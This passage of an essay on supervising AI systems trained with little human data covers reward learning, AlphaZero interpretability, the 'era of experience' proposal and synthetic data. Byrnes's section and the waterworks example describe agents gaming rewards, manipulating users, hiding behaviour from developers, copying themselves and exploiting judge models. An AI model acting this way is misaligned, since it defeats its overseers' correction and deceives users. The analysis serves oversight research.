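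A supervisor who knows the original rules can check the new skills by breaking them into familiar steps. Going from "bae" to "a", for example, takes two. If reinforcement learning mostly builds new skills out of pretrained ones, a supervisor may be able to ask the model for the smaller steps, as in debate. This works only while the model can still supply the steps and there are few enough to check.

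### Mathematics that a computer can check

In formal mathematics, a supervisor can sometimes avoid elicitation. When a proof is written in the programming language Lean, a computer can check that each step follows from the previous ones by fixed rules. The supervisor doesn't need to know whether the model believes the proof, or whether the model's skill came from pretraining or reinforcement learning.

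OpenAI's recent work shows both the value and the limits of such checks. In February 2026, OpenAI released attempts at ten research problems in *Our First Proof submissions* and noted that their correctness was "hard to establish without expert review". In August, it announced solutions to ten long-standing problems, and Quartz reported that all ten came with complete Lean proofs.

The October release was much larger. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that it consists of 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results, with Lean versions of many of the proofs. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the model was given about 4,000 problems, and OpenAI acknowledges that some results without a Lean version could contain errors. The independent panel of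 mathematicians OpenAI consulted has not endorsed the findings, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

A correct new proof is a truth that no human text contained, at least in that form. The release doesn't settle the dispute about sharpening, since OpenAI has not disclosed which model it used, and outsiders can't compare that model with its base. For the manuscripts without a Lean version, an expert, another model or both still have to judge the argument. With a Lean proof, people only have to check that the formal statement matches the original problem, which is usually far easier than checking the proof. But there is no comparable way to state formally that a piece of advice is harmless.

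### Readable reasoning as an inheritance

Where no formal check exists, people can read a model's reasoning and look for mistakes or bad intentions. This is possible because pretraining teaches models to write in human languages. R1-Zero would have earned the same reward for reasoning in any notation, but it started from a model that wrote in words. It sometimes switched between English and Chinese within one line of reasoning, probably because these were the main languages of its pretraining text. Shen and colleagues' chess models, which learned only from moves, reason entirely in moves.

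Nothing in R1-Zero's reward preserved what the model had inherited from pretraining. Training included a small penalty for moving away from a reference model, but Guo and colleagues replaced the reference with the current model every 400 steps. The penalty could therefore slow the model's drift but could not keep it close to the base model.

To train DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning. The resulting model scored 59.0% on AIME, compared with R1-Zero's 77.9%. DeepSeek attributes the lower score to the small number of examples. Further training raised accuracy to 79.8%. DeepSeek also added a reward for the share of words in the intended language, which slightly reduced performance. Despite this reward, some output from the next stage was chaotic, so DeepSeek filtered out mixed languages and long paragraphs before using it as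 training data.

Readability restored in this way is weaker evidence of how a model reaches its answers, because people and another language model had rewritten the example reasoning in a conversational style. Guo and colleagues warn that the vivid, first-person tone mostly reflects their own design choices and may lead readers to trust the reasoning more than they should.

How much reinforcement learning reduces readability seems to depend on the amount of training and on what it rewards. Yue and colleagues found that the base model assigned high probability to their trained model's solutions, so the writing had probably changed little, though they tested this on only two problems. In the experiment with artificial symbols, longer training replaced simple steps with combined ones that are harder to follow, because the token limit favored short solutions. R1-Zero could use up to 65,536 tokens,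 and its responses grew longer instead. A developer who rewards brevity to save computing costs may therefore also be rewarding reasoning that skips steps a reviewer needs.

The October 2026 manuscripts add little on this point because OpenAI published only abridged summaries of the model's reasoning, for ten of the 372 groups, so readers cannot tell how legible the original was. Developers could try to protect good reasoning by rewarding it directly. Zhang and colleagues found that rewarding correct steps as well as correct answers reduced reward hacking and made the reasoning more accurate. But they knew every correct step in advance because they had generated the problems themselves, whereas no supervisor knows the correct steps for an open research problem.

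## AlphaZero and proposed general agents that learn without human data

AlphaZero, a game-playing program from the AI company DeepMind, started with random weights and trained without any human games, whereas DeepSeek-R1-Zero started from a model trained on trillions of words. AlphaZero became far better at chess than any human player, so researchers can study its network to see which human concepts a system learns without human data. David Silver, who led the work, now wants to build a general superintelligence that also learns from its own experience. The oversight methods described so far would have much less human knowledge to draw on in such a system.

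### How AlphaZero learns chess

Silver's earlier program AlphaGo learned partly from games people had played (MIT Technology Review, *How AlphaZero has rewritten the rules of game play on its own*, 2019). AlphaZero gets only the rules, which determine the legal moves and the result of a finished game.

Its neural network takes a position and produces a probability P for each legal move and a value v for the position, from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). At first both are meaningless. Before each move, the program explores possible continuations, and at every position it reaches, it follows the move with the highest score

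Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average value of the continuations tried so far after the move, n is the number of times the search has tried the move, N is the total number of tries for all moves from that position, and c controls how much the search explores. Suppose that c is 1 and the search has made 100 tries. It has tried move A 79 times, and A has an average value of 0.20 and a network probability of 0.6. It has tried move B 21 times, and B has an average value of 0.10 and a network probability of 0.4. A scores 0.20 + 0.6 × 10/80 = 0.275 and B scores 0.10 + 0.4 × 10/22 = 0.282, so the search tries B next, even though A has the higher average value so far.

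In self-play, the program then chooses a move with probability proportional to the number of times it tried that move. After the game, training shifts the network's probabilities towards these proportions (from 60% and 40% towards 79% and 21% in the example) and its value for each position towards the game's result. If the network gave a position 0.2 and the player went on to win, the squared error is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64.

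AlphaZero can learn from a random start because some searches reach checkmate, where the rules always determine the correct result, whatever the network's estimate. The network first learns to evaluate positions just before the end. Searches from earlier positions can then rely on those estimates, so accurate values gradually spread back towards the opening without a person judging any move.

### Human concepts inside AlphaZero

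In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) tested whether AlphaZero represents concepts that people use to talk about chess. They trained linear probes on its activations at different layers and stages of training to see where in the network a concept appeared and when. A computer can work out many of these concepts from the board, such as which side has more valuable pieces or how exposed a king is, so the researchers had as many correct labels as they needed.

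"Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero" reports evidence that the network acquires a broad range of human chess knowledge. Piece values were important early in training. When the researchers predicted the network's evaluations from piece counts, the weights moved towards the conventional values, in which a knight is worth about three pawns and a queen about nine. Subtler ideas, such as king safety and piece mobility, became important later. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and a co-author, also examined how the program's choice of openings changed as it trained.

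This is evidence that a system can arrive at human concepts without human data. But the approximate piece values in chess books follow from how the pieces move, so any player who wants to win has a reason to learn them. The experiment covered concepts that people had already defined and that help predict who will win. A successful probe also shows only that the information can be read from the network, not that the network uses it to choose moves.

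### Concepts that human players lacked

In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut and colleagues looked for knowledge in AlphaZero that people lack. They first used AlphaZero's training history to help select complex positions, since positions on which stronger and weaker versions disagree are likely to require something the weaker ones had not learned. They then used the network's activations to extract directions that might represent concepts, without naming the concepts in advance.

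The researchers used two filters to remove concepts that were useless or already familiar to humans. To test whether a concept was informative, they tried to teach it to another AI agent by training the agent on example positions. To test whether it was new, they used spectral analysis to find the main directions of variation in two sets of activations, one from AlphaZero's own games and one from human games. If the directions from AlphaZero's games reproduce a concept better than those from human games, the concept is probably missing from human play.

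Four of the world's top grandmasters then solved puzzles that illustrated the concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves, and tried new puzzles built on the same concepts. All four improved. Four players are too few to show how well other people would learn, and some of the improvement may have come from practice with that type of puzzle. Still, the result suggests that people can learn from a system that has no language if they receive good examples.

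Schut and colleagues also attribute some of the differences between the grandmasters and AlphaZero to their aims. AlphaZero has learned to evaluate positions accurately, assuming that both sides play perfectly, while a grandmaster has to beat a particular opponent who makes mistakes, and do so in limited time. The definition of success can therefore affect what a system learns to represent, even when the board and the rules are the same.

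Every stage of this work relied on chess having an exact measure of success. The researchers could treat AlphaZero's moves as correct because it wins, so they could grade a grandmaster's answer by comparing it with AlphaZero's. Harm and honesty have no such measure. If someone extracted an unfamiliar concept of acceptable risk from a medical agent and taught it to doctors, the doctors might learn to predict the agent's choices very well, but that would not tell them whether the choices were acceptable.

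### The era of experience

AlphaZero's method requires a game that a computer can play millions of times. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) proposes extending learning by trial and error to the open world. It argues that imitating people can reproduce human abilities but probably can't produce superhuman ones in many important fields. It also argues that developers have used up, or will soon use up, most of the human data that could improve a strong system.

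Their main example is AlphaProof, DeepMind's program for formal mathematics. It started with about 100,000 proofs by human mathematicians, then generated 100 million more by interacting with a proof checker. AlphaProof therefore began with human data, although human proofs made up only about 0.1% of the total.

Silver and Sutton want agents to learn continuously over months or years, and to act through sensors, computer programs and laboratory equipment as well as conversation. At present, a model's reward often comes from an expert who judges what it proposes before anyone knows the consequences. Silver and Sutton call this human prejudgement and argue that it limits an agent to strategies the expert can appreciate. They want *grounded* rewards instead, which come from the consequences of the agent's actions. For example, a grounded reward for a cake recipe would depend on whether somebody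 enjoyed the cake, rather than on an expert's rating from reading the recipe.

Rewarding agents for the results of their actions could remove one reason for scalable oversight, because a person who can't tell whether a recipe will work can still taste the result. For other tasks, the consequences appear too late or nobody notices them. If an agent designs a drug that causes harm after 20 years, a reward based on the first year of trials won't reflect that harm, so someone still has to judge the design in advance.

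Grounded rewards can still involve people. Silver and Sutton give the example of a dog, which learns entirely from experience even though that experience includes people. Their definition of experience therefore doesn't exclude pretraining. They expect agents to learn "predominantly" from experience and say that today's technology provides a sufficient foundation.

### How the reward would follow human wishes

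Silver and Sutton recognise that an agent pursuing one fixed signal, such as profit, would not do whatever its user asks. They suggest using a neural network that computes a reward from the agent's interactions with the user and the environment. If the user asks to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. Feedback from the user, such as how satisfied they are, then adjusts the network.

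They describe this as optimisation at two levels. In a simple version, the agent receives a list of measurements s and the reward is their sum, weighted by w:

lower level: the agent finds the behaviour π(w) that maximises the total of w · s over time

upper level: the system chooses the w for which π(w) gets the best feedback from the user

Suppose the reward gives half its weight to sleep, as a share of eight hours, and half to steps, as a share of 10,000. If a user sleeps seven hours and walks 8,000 steps, the agent's reward is 0.5 × 0.875 + 0.5 × 0.8 ≈ 0.84. If the agent persuades the user to sleep eight hours but walk only 7,000 steps, its reward rises to 0.85. A user who feels sluggish as a result can complain, and the upper level then gives steps more weight. A few complaints could guide a great deal of learning, much of it in situations the user never sees.

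Silver and Sutton think this could correct a bad reward before it does serious damage. In a well-known thought experiment, a system told to make paperclips turns everything on Earth into them. Under their proposal, the reward would change in response to people's concern long before that happened. They also expect slow physical experiments, such as drug trials, to limit how fast an AI system can improve itself. But they grant that the approach does not guarantee perfect alignment, that autonomous agents give people fewer chances to intervene, and that moving away from human data may make systems harder to interpret.

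That last risk follows partly from their own aims. They consider it highly unlikely that human language is the best medium for computation and expect a self-learning system to find better ones. They argue that someone who learned to reason only from human writing a thousand years ago might have explained physics in religious terms, and that it took experiments to get beyond that. Experiments can correct mistaken beliefs about physics, but if the agent stops reasoning in words, reviewers can no longer read its reasoning. Reading the reasoning is one of the few forms of oversight that DeepSeek-R1-Zero partly preserved.

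### Ineffable Intelligence

Fortune (2026) reported in January that Silver had left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, a London company. The company's stated ambition goes further than the paper's. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*, Silver wants a superintelligence that "self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge". In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, written for the investment firm Sequoia Capital, Huang and Lin say the planned "superlearner" will discover everything through its own experience, from basic motor skills to intellectual breakthroughs, with "No pre-training".

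The company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026, at a valuation of $5 billion. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’*, calls this the largest seed investment ever made in Europe. The British government also invested through its fund Sovereign AI (2026), which offers its portfolio companies access to the country's largest AI supercomputers. In June, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* that Google Cloud would provide the computing infrastructure, using Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips.

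The backgrounds of the six people who joined as "cofounders" by September suggest how the company may proceed. Three of them, Junhyuk Oh, Wojciech Czarnecki and Chris Apps, worked with Silver on AlphaStar, a program that beat top players at the video game StarCraft II. Oh, who will run reinforcement learning, was among the first researchers to use AI to discover new reinforcement learning algorithms. Kahn takes his arrival as a sign that the company will automate some of its research. Czarnecki, who will oversee the science team, has studied how many agents learn to cooperate and compete.

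Money and experienced staff are not evidence that the approach will work outside games. Silver and Sutton say that earlier agents of this kind never progressed from simulations with precisely defined rewards to open-ended problems in the real world. Sutton has also cofounded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that keep learning from their own experience, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. If either company later lets its agents read human text, many of the difficulties below would be less severe.

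### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes, who researches the alignment of reinforcement learning agents, agrees with Silver and Sutton that such agents are the likely future of powerful AI. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he argues that their plan for steering these agents would fail and that nobody else has a good plan either.

His first concern is specification gaming, in which behaviour earns a high reward without being what the designer wanted. An agent rewarded for steps counted by a wearable tracker could fasten the tracker to a paint shaker, and one rewarded for good exam results in Spanish could bribe the examiner. A reward based on the user's feedback has the same weakness, because an agent could pressure or manipulate the user into giving positive feedback.

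Silver and Sutton would reply that the upper level can change the reward when this happens. Byrnes imagines a reward with 100 adjustable weights, as in the formula above but with more measurements. If every setting of the weights rewards some dangerous behaviour, a better procedure for choosing among settings doesn't help. He adds that he may be misreading the proposal, since the paper describes it only briefly.

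Even a perfect reward would leave a second problem, known as goal misgeneralization. An agent that plans ahead evaluates a plan using a learned estimate of its value, because the reward comes only after the agent has acted. In unfamiliar situations, the estimate can differ from the reward. Byrnes compares this with a person who refuses an addictive drug because of their learned values, even though the drug would be rewarding. Some people even take medicines that block the pleasure. This is usually good in people, but an agent that acts to keep its reward from changing is much more worrying. If its plan is to copy itself to another computer, correcting the estimate afterwards would be too late to prevent that.

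For now, developers can train an agent, watch it misbehave, change the reward and try again. Byrnes expects this to keep working for quite a while and to be profitable. It stops working once an agent plans well enough to foresee that the developers will change it, because the agent can then hide whatever would prompt the change.

Byrnes argues that pretraining supplies behaviour as well as knowledge. A language model that sees the letter "a" come next in a text learns to write "a" there itself, so it acquires human habits directly from observation. An agent that watches a man queue for ice cream learns that queueing leads to ice cream, but it has no reason to queue unless it already wants ice cream. Byrnes considers a language model's apparent kindness some evidence that the kindness is real, because the model inherits its tendencies from people. He thinks the same behaviour in an agent that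 had not inherited them would almost certainly be an act.

The argument against the two-level reward is persuasive but limited. Silver and Sutton's correction works only for harm that the user notices in time and reports freely, and nothing in their sketch ensures that a very capable agent will leave the user able to do both. Byrnes's "almost certainly" is harder to accept, because he relies on analogies and on reasoning about algorithms, and an agent may lack concern for people without having the ability or opportunity to deceive them. He thinks a suitable reward probably exists, since something in the human brain makes most people care about others, but nobody knows how that part of the brain works.

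A commenter on the post suggests that developers may have to solve specification gaming anyway to make systems very capable, and that the solution would also help with alignment. This is plausible for failures that make a product useless, such as a fitness agent shaking the tracker, but less so for an agent that does its job well and behaves badly only when nobody can tell. In a podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver says he doesn't claim to have the answers and that an enormous amount of research is still needed.

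### The four methods without human text

Suppose an agent has learned to run a city's waterworks without training on any text. It observes pressure, flow and chemical sensors, operates pumps and valves, and earns reward for low costs and for sensor readings that indicate clean water. It proposes a new way to treat the water, and the operators want to know whether the water will be safe to drink.

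**Debate** between two copies of the agent, one assigned to defend the plan and the other to oppose it, fails because neither can state its reasons in a form the operators understand. The copies would learn language very slowly from the operators' verdicts alone.

The method still partly works if the debaters can point to evidence, as they did by revealing pixels in the experiment with handwritten digits. The operators could assign Alice the claim "the water is safe" and let Bob choose which taps a laboratory tests. If ten of 10,000 taps carry contaminated water, testing five at random finds a contaminated one only about 0.5% of the time. If Bob can predict where contamination will appear, he could find a contaminated tap with a single test, and the laboratory's result would give him a grounded reward. But this works only if there is a test for whatever makes the water unsafe and the operators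 know to use it.

**Constitutional AI** fails because the agent can't understand the written principle. "Choose the less harmful response" has no connection to anything the agent has learned. If the operators asked it to choose between plan A and plan B, the probabilities it assigned to the two letters would have nothing to do with harm. Worked examples wouldn't fix this, because they would have to teach the agent what harm is. The operators would then be training the agent on labels, and the written principle would do nothing.

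Unsupervised elicitation depends on how a model processes statements, so it fails when the researcher can't write statements that the agent understands. Contrast-consistent search needs a claim and its denial, and a set of sensor readings has no denial. A researcher could instead attach one of two arbitrary symbols to the readings. But the symbols mean nothing to the agent, so there is no reason to expect the difference between the two sets of activations to depend on whether the water is safe.

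Internal coherence maximization might still run on an agent that can continue a pattern of labels from examples. It would find labels that are easy to predict from one another, but the operators could not tell the agent that the labels should be about safety. For an agent built around reward, the most salient pattern might well be whether a situation leads to high or low reward. The method would then label water "good" whenever the sensors read clean, even when they are wrong.

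Weak-to-strong generalization gets further because its labels don't have to be in words. The operators can mark thousands of past situations as safe or unsafe and train a classifier on the agent's activations, much as Burns and colleagues used AlexNet's labels with models that had learned from images alone. But generalization from flawed labels to the intended concept fails, or at least loses its main support. The agent probably represents contamination that its sensors detect, because that affects its reward. It is much less likely to represent a pollutant that they miss. If the operators don't know about this pollutant either, their labels can't supply the missing information.

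One advantage of an agent trained without human text is that it is less likely than a pretrained model to have a ready-made concept of what an operator would say. It would lose this advantage under Silver and Sutton's scheme, because an agent whose reward depends on people's feedback benefits from predicting that feedback.

| Method | Step that fails | What could still work |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Giving reasons the judge can follow | Pointing to evidence that a test can settle |
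| Constitutional AI | Reading the principle | Nothing that uses the principle |
| Unsupervised elicitation | Posing the question as a statement | Finding patterns without knowing what they mean |
| Weak-to-strong generalization | Reaching the intended concept from flawed labels | Eliciting what the agent needed for its reward |

In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes also argues that using AI systems to supervise other AI systems is unlikely to help with future agents of this kind. One reason for concern is that developers write these agents' reward functions in code, whereas they can instruct a language model in ordinary language. The waterworks example supports his argument about methods that rely on the agent's own understanding of language, but it doesn't rule out supervision by a different system that has read human text.

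### A pretrained model as judge

The most practical reply is to keep a pretrained language model to monitor the agent. The model could read a principle such as "do not endanger people's health", compare it with a description of the agent's plan, and reward or veto the plan. The neural network that computes the reward in Silver and Sutton's scheme could be a language model. Developers would then not have to define harm in code, which would weaken Byrnes's point about reward functions.

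The judge would supply the concept of harm but would lack the agent's knowledge. It would see that the agent plans to lower the pressure in one district every night, but would not know that this draws polluted groundwater into old pipes. In Constitutional AI, the judge and the assistant come from the same kind of pretrained model, so the judge usually understands what the assistant writes. An agent that acts through valves, or communicates in code it developed for its own use, may pursue a strategy no person has ever described, and the text the judge was trained on would be of little use in understanding it.

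Rewarding the agent for the judge's approval can also train it to exploit the judge's mistakes. Suppose the agent can generate 1,000 harmful plans that would each save money, and each has an independent 0.1% chance of getting past the judge. The probability that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. An agent that learns from the judge's responses can do better than chance by searching for the kinds of plans that get through. Kenton and colleagues slowed a similar problem by adding a critic, but their critic was a copy of the model it criticised and could write in English. A copy of this agent could not, so the critic would have to be another language model, which would know as little about groundwater as the judge does.

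Developers could also train a language model to translate the agent's activations into words. It would need examples of activations paired with correct descriptions, and people can provide those only for situations they understand. Developers therefore can't use the examples to tell whether the trained language model is a direct translator or a human simulator, so that problem remains even with a separate model.

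### Learning language from people

An agent could instead learn language as a child does, by living among people who talk to it. This is compatible with Silver and Sutton's description of the era of experience, since conversation is part of the agent's environment. The agent could then read principles, take part in debates and answer questions, so overseers could apply all four methods to it.

An agent that learns from conversation might need a lot of it. Someone who speaks 150 words a minute for eight hours a day produces about 26 million words a year. The base model behind DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, or very roughly 11 trillion words, which would take that speaker about 400,000 years. An agent may not need that much, since children learn to talk from a tiny fraction of it, but nobody knows how much of a child's speed comes from inborn abilities that an agent would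 lack. The agent could learn much faster by reading books and websites, but that would amount to pretraining at a later stage.

Whether an agent learns language before or after it learns to pursue a reward could matter, even if the amount of text were the same. A language model learns "safe" from the many ways people use the word, before anyone rewards it for saying anything. An agent that already pursues a reward would learn the word partly as a means to that reward. If saying "the water is safe" reliably leads operators to approve a plan, the agent has an incentive to say it, whether or not it also knows what people mean by it. The same could happen to a pretrained model during reinforcement learning, but it starts with the ordinary use of the word.

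Words also may not cover everything the agent knows. Burns illustrated this problem with MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero. Teaching an agent the word "leak" lets it report leaks, but it might have a more useful category for which no human word exists. Schut and colleagues dealt with this by showing people examples instead of finding a name, and they could check the result because chess has a correct answer. As Byrnes's example of the ice-cream queue implies, an agent may also learn exactly what people consider harmful and remain indifferent to it. This would still be an improvement for oversight, since the agent would have the knowledge developers want to elicit, but they would need a way to make it report that knowledge truthfully.

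### Convergence on shared concepts

The last reply is that capable systems may arrive at human concepts by themselves. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, developed by John Wentworth, the structure of the world makes certain summaries especially useful for prediction. For example, the temperature and pressure of a gas are enough to predict how it will affect something a metre away, and the position of each molecule hardly matters. Very different learners would therefore come to represent temperature. The platonic representation hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, holds that as neural networks become more capable, their representations increasingly match in which things they place close together, even if some networks learn from images and others from text.

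AlphaZero provides some of the best evidence that an agent can learn human concepts without human data, because it trained on no human games. McGrath and colleagues found many human concepts in it, but Schut and colleagues also found concepts that human games lack. Comparisons between image models and language models are weaker evidence about such an agent, because people chose what to photograph and what to write about.

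The concepts that converge also seem to be ones that help with prediction or winning. An agent at a waterworks needs a concept like pressure, whatever its reward. It needs a concept like "harmful" only if harm to people affects its observations and reward. If customers complain when the water makes them ill, a reward based on complaints gives the agent a reason to represent illness that leads to complaints. That concept would exclude illness that nobody traces to the water, although people would count it as harm. "Honest" is even harder to learn this way, because a statement can mislead someone without any visible consequence.

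Even if convergence succeeds and the agent has a concept very close to "harmful", the supervisor still has to find it. This would not take many correct labels, because under the earlier bound, lengthening the list of concepts from 16 to 1,000 raises the number that suffices only from 116 to 199. But systematic mistakes in the labels would cause the same problem as with a pretrained model if the agent has also learned to predict the operators' approval.

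An agent's internal representation of a concept may also change after the supervisor has located it. According to Sequoia Capital, Sutton and his cofounder Khurram Javed hold that the world is far more complex than any agent, so an agent has to keep updating its approximations. If they are right, a probe that detects "contaminated" in the waterworks agent's activations in March may be detecting something else by June. Operators could retrain the probe on new labels for contamination they can measure themselves, but for contamination that only the agent can detect, they would have no labels to show that the probe had stopped working.

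## Models trained on synthetic data

Many developers train a new language model partly on text that an earlier model wrote or rewrote, though few do without human text altogether. The new model still learns a human language, so developers can use all four oversight methods on it. Whether it has the knowledge those methods need depends on what the earlier model passed on.

### Three kinds of synthetic data

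In rewording, a model paraphrases a human document, for example by turning a forum thread into questions and answers. In teacher-written data, a model, often stronger than the one being trained, writes new text, such as a lesson on fractions, from a topic or a short passage. In self-set problems, a model invents tasks and solves them, and a program checks the solutions. Real datasets often mix these methods.

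| Kind of data | Facts | Concepts | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded human text | The original, minus what the rewriter leaves out | Mostly the original | The original and the rewriter |
| Teacher-written text | The teacher's memory, and any passage it was given | The teacher | The teacher |
| Self-set problems | Almost none | "Correct", as the checking program defines it | Practice, on top of earlier pretraining |

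*It's All Training* (2026) describes SYNTH, a dataset of almost 80 billion tokens that the AI company PleIAs made mainly from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. One model wrote questions about each passage, and another answered them with the passage in view. The facts therefore came from Wikipedia's editors, but the answering model had learned its way of reasoning from a much more capable language model. A model with 600 million parameters trained on SYNTH scored 16 to 17 percentage points higher on multiple-choice tests than identical models trained on Wikipedia or educational documents, even after those two had received post-training. The SYNTH model did much worse than comparable open models on tests of broad web knowledge, which its source articles did not cover.

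Even careful rewording transfers facts slowly. *AFCS* (2026) continued training a 7-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens of synthetic text and tested it on PopQA, a set of factual questions. Accuracy rose from 23.1% to about 26% with two standard rewording methods, and to 29.8% with a method that builds the new text around individual facts. The gains over the original model include the effect of extra training, so the comparison between methods is more informative. It suggests that standard rewording loses facts that a more careful method would keep.

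### The phi models

Microsoft's phi models are a well-documented attempt to replace most web text with text written by a teacher model. According to *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023), the training data for phi-1.5 included about 20 billion tokens of synthetic "textbook-like" text on 20,000 chosen topics. The only human-written part of the data was 6 billion tokens of filtered code.

Later versions used web text again. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) describes the data for phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model. The researchers created 50 types of synthetic dataset, usually starting from a human-written "seed", such as a passage from a book or web page that required some reasoning. A language model turned the seed into an exercise or a discussion, then criticised and revised its own draft. For code, the researchers also had a model write an instruction for an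 existing program, and kept the pair only if a program regenerated from the instruction closely matched the original.

The process still relied on people's writing. Abdin and colleagues found that small errors in the seeds could severely damage the synthetic documents, and that questions written by people were substantially more effective than synthetic ones. In the final mixture, 40% of the training tokens were synthetic, and training went through that 40% about 14 times. Reworded web pages and filtered web pages made up 15% each. Another 20% was code, some of it synthetic, and 10% came from sources such as books and academic papers.

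Synthetic text can teach reasoning better than human text because of the order of its steps. A person may solve a mathematics problem on scrap paper and then write the answer first, so a model trained on this text has to predict the answer before any of the work. A language model generates each word of a solution from the words before it, so another model can learn the steps more easily.

Phi-4 outperformed GPT-4o, which Abdin and colleagues call its teacher, on graduate-level science questions (56.1% against 50.6%) and competition mathematics (80.4% against 74.6%). It also did well on mathematics contests held after the researchers collected all their training data, so memorised test questions can't explain its ability. But some of the improvement came from post-training.

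On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, phi-4 scored 3.0%, compared with 39.4% for GPT-4o. Size explains part of this gap, since Qwen 2.5, another model with 14 billion parameters, scored 5.4%. Phi-4's post-training also included data meant to reduce made-up answers, so it may have declined some questions.

An experiment on pretraining gives clearer evidence. Abdin and colleagues trained two 13-billion-parameter models without any original web pages and compared them with the earlier phi-3-medium, which was trained on both web and synthetic text. The table gives the differences in percentage points.

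| Training data | Mathematics (MATH) | Code (HumanEval) | Exam questions (MMLU) | Trivia (TriviaQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic only | +4.9 | +12.1 | +0.8 | −14.8 |
| Half synthetic, half reworded web pages | +8.1 | +13.3 | +0.3 | −7.7 |

Reworded web pages removed about half of the loss in factual recall, as expected if rewording preserves many of the original facts. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the synthetic data included sources that phi-3 had not seen. Still, training on synthetic data clearly affected skills and facts differently. Models trained only on synthetic data also made up more answers.

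A model like this might judge a step-by-step argument reasonably well but judge poorly whether a drug interaction is real. As with the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance*, a search tool could supply some of the missing facts. These experiments did not test how well the models understand concepts such as "harmful" or "misleading", and scores on exam questions are little evidence either way.

### Problems a model sets itself

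In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a single language model both proposes and solves programming tasks. Each task consists of a program, an input and an output, and the model has to work out one of these from the others. For example, it may be given a program that reverses a list and then removes the first item, along with the output [2, 1], and have to find an input. The software checks the answer by running the program, so it accepts both [1, 2, 3] and [1, 2, 7].

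The model also earns a reward for proposing useful tasks. If s is the share of attempts in which it solves a task, the reward for proposing that task is

1 − s if s is between 0 and 1, and 0 if s is exactly 0 or 1

A task the model solves in six of eight attempts gets a reward of 0.25, and one it solves in two of eight gets 0.75. The reward is highest for tasks the model can barely solve, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring tasks of moderate difficulty. A task the model never solves gets no reward, so the method needs a model that can already write working programs and sometimes predict what they do.

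Pretraining supplies that ability. "Zero data" means that reinforcement learning used no outside problems or answers, but it started from pretrained models. On coding and mathematics combined, the resulting model beat models trained on tens of thousands of problems chosen by people by an average of 1.8 points. Larger starting models gained more: 5.7 points with 3 billion parameters, 10.2 with 7 billion and 13.2 with 14 billion.

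A model's earlier training also seemed to matter. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model specialised in code started 3.6 points behind the general version in mathematics and finished 0.7 points ahead. One pair of models is weak evidence, but the result fits the idea that this training builds on skills the model already has.

Running a program shows what it outputs, but not whether the program is harmful or whether the reasoning that produced an answer is acceptable. Zhao and colleagues report that a Llama model trained this way occasionally wrote worrying reasoning. A reward based only on correct answers does nothing to discourage such reasoning. An overseer who wanted to use the concept "harmful" would have to hope that the model had retained it from pretraining.

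### How much synthetic text developers use

Outsiders can't determine what share of the pretraining text for the leading models of 2026 is synthetic. *It's All Training* reports that many frontier developers have built synthetic datasets for their own use, none of them public. It also reports that many recent major models, including ones from Moonshot's Kimi team, MiniMax and Nvidia, rely on some form of rewording.

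Arcee AI, which releases open models, has published more detail. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a 400-billion-parameter model trained on 17 trillion tokens of web and synthetic text, sampled from a mixture of 20 trillion. The developers generated more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens for the mixture. If all of these went into it and the sample had the same proportions, at least 40% of the training text was synthetic. This is one open model, and the closed models may differ.

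### Model collapse

Repeatedly training a model on synthetic text may cause it to lose knowledge. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) defines model collapse as the gradual decline in performance when developers repeatedly train generative models on their own output. It attributes the decline mainly to a progressive loss of information about the real data. Shumailov and colleagues drew wide attention to this risk in 2024.

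Rare knowledge is especially likely to be lost when models train on synthetic data. Suppose a fact appears in one of 1,000 human documents. A model learns exactly how often each fact appears and writes 1,000 new documents. A second model does the same with those documents, and so on. The chance that the fact is missing from the first synthetic set is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. Once it is missing, no later model can learn it from this data. After ten generations, the chance that it has disappeared is about 84%, even though no model made an error.

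A fact that appears in 100 of the documents is much less likely to be lost. A general concept such as "harmful" is likewise unlikely to disappear, because people use it in so many contexts. Unusual applications of it, such as a risk that affects only people with a rare disease, could disappear much sooner. A judge would then work well on ordinary cases but miss the ones where oversight might be most useful.

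The simplest remedy is to keep the human documents. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that collapse no longer occurred when researchers added synthetic data to the real data instead of replacing the real data. In the example above, the fact would then remain in every training set. But accumulating too much synthetic data can still produce a worse final model than training on real data alone, according to a finding recounted in *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025).

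The risk of model collapse is lower for Phi-4 and SYNTH than in the worst case, because their developers started from human documents and deliberately varied the tasks. The risk would be greater if developers stopped preserving human text or could no longer tell it apart from model-written text on the web.

### Subliminal learning

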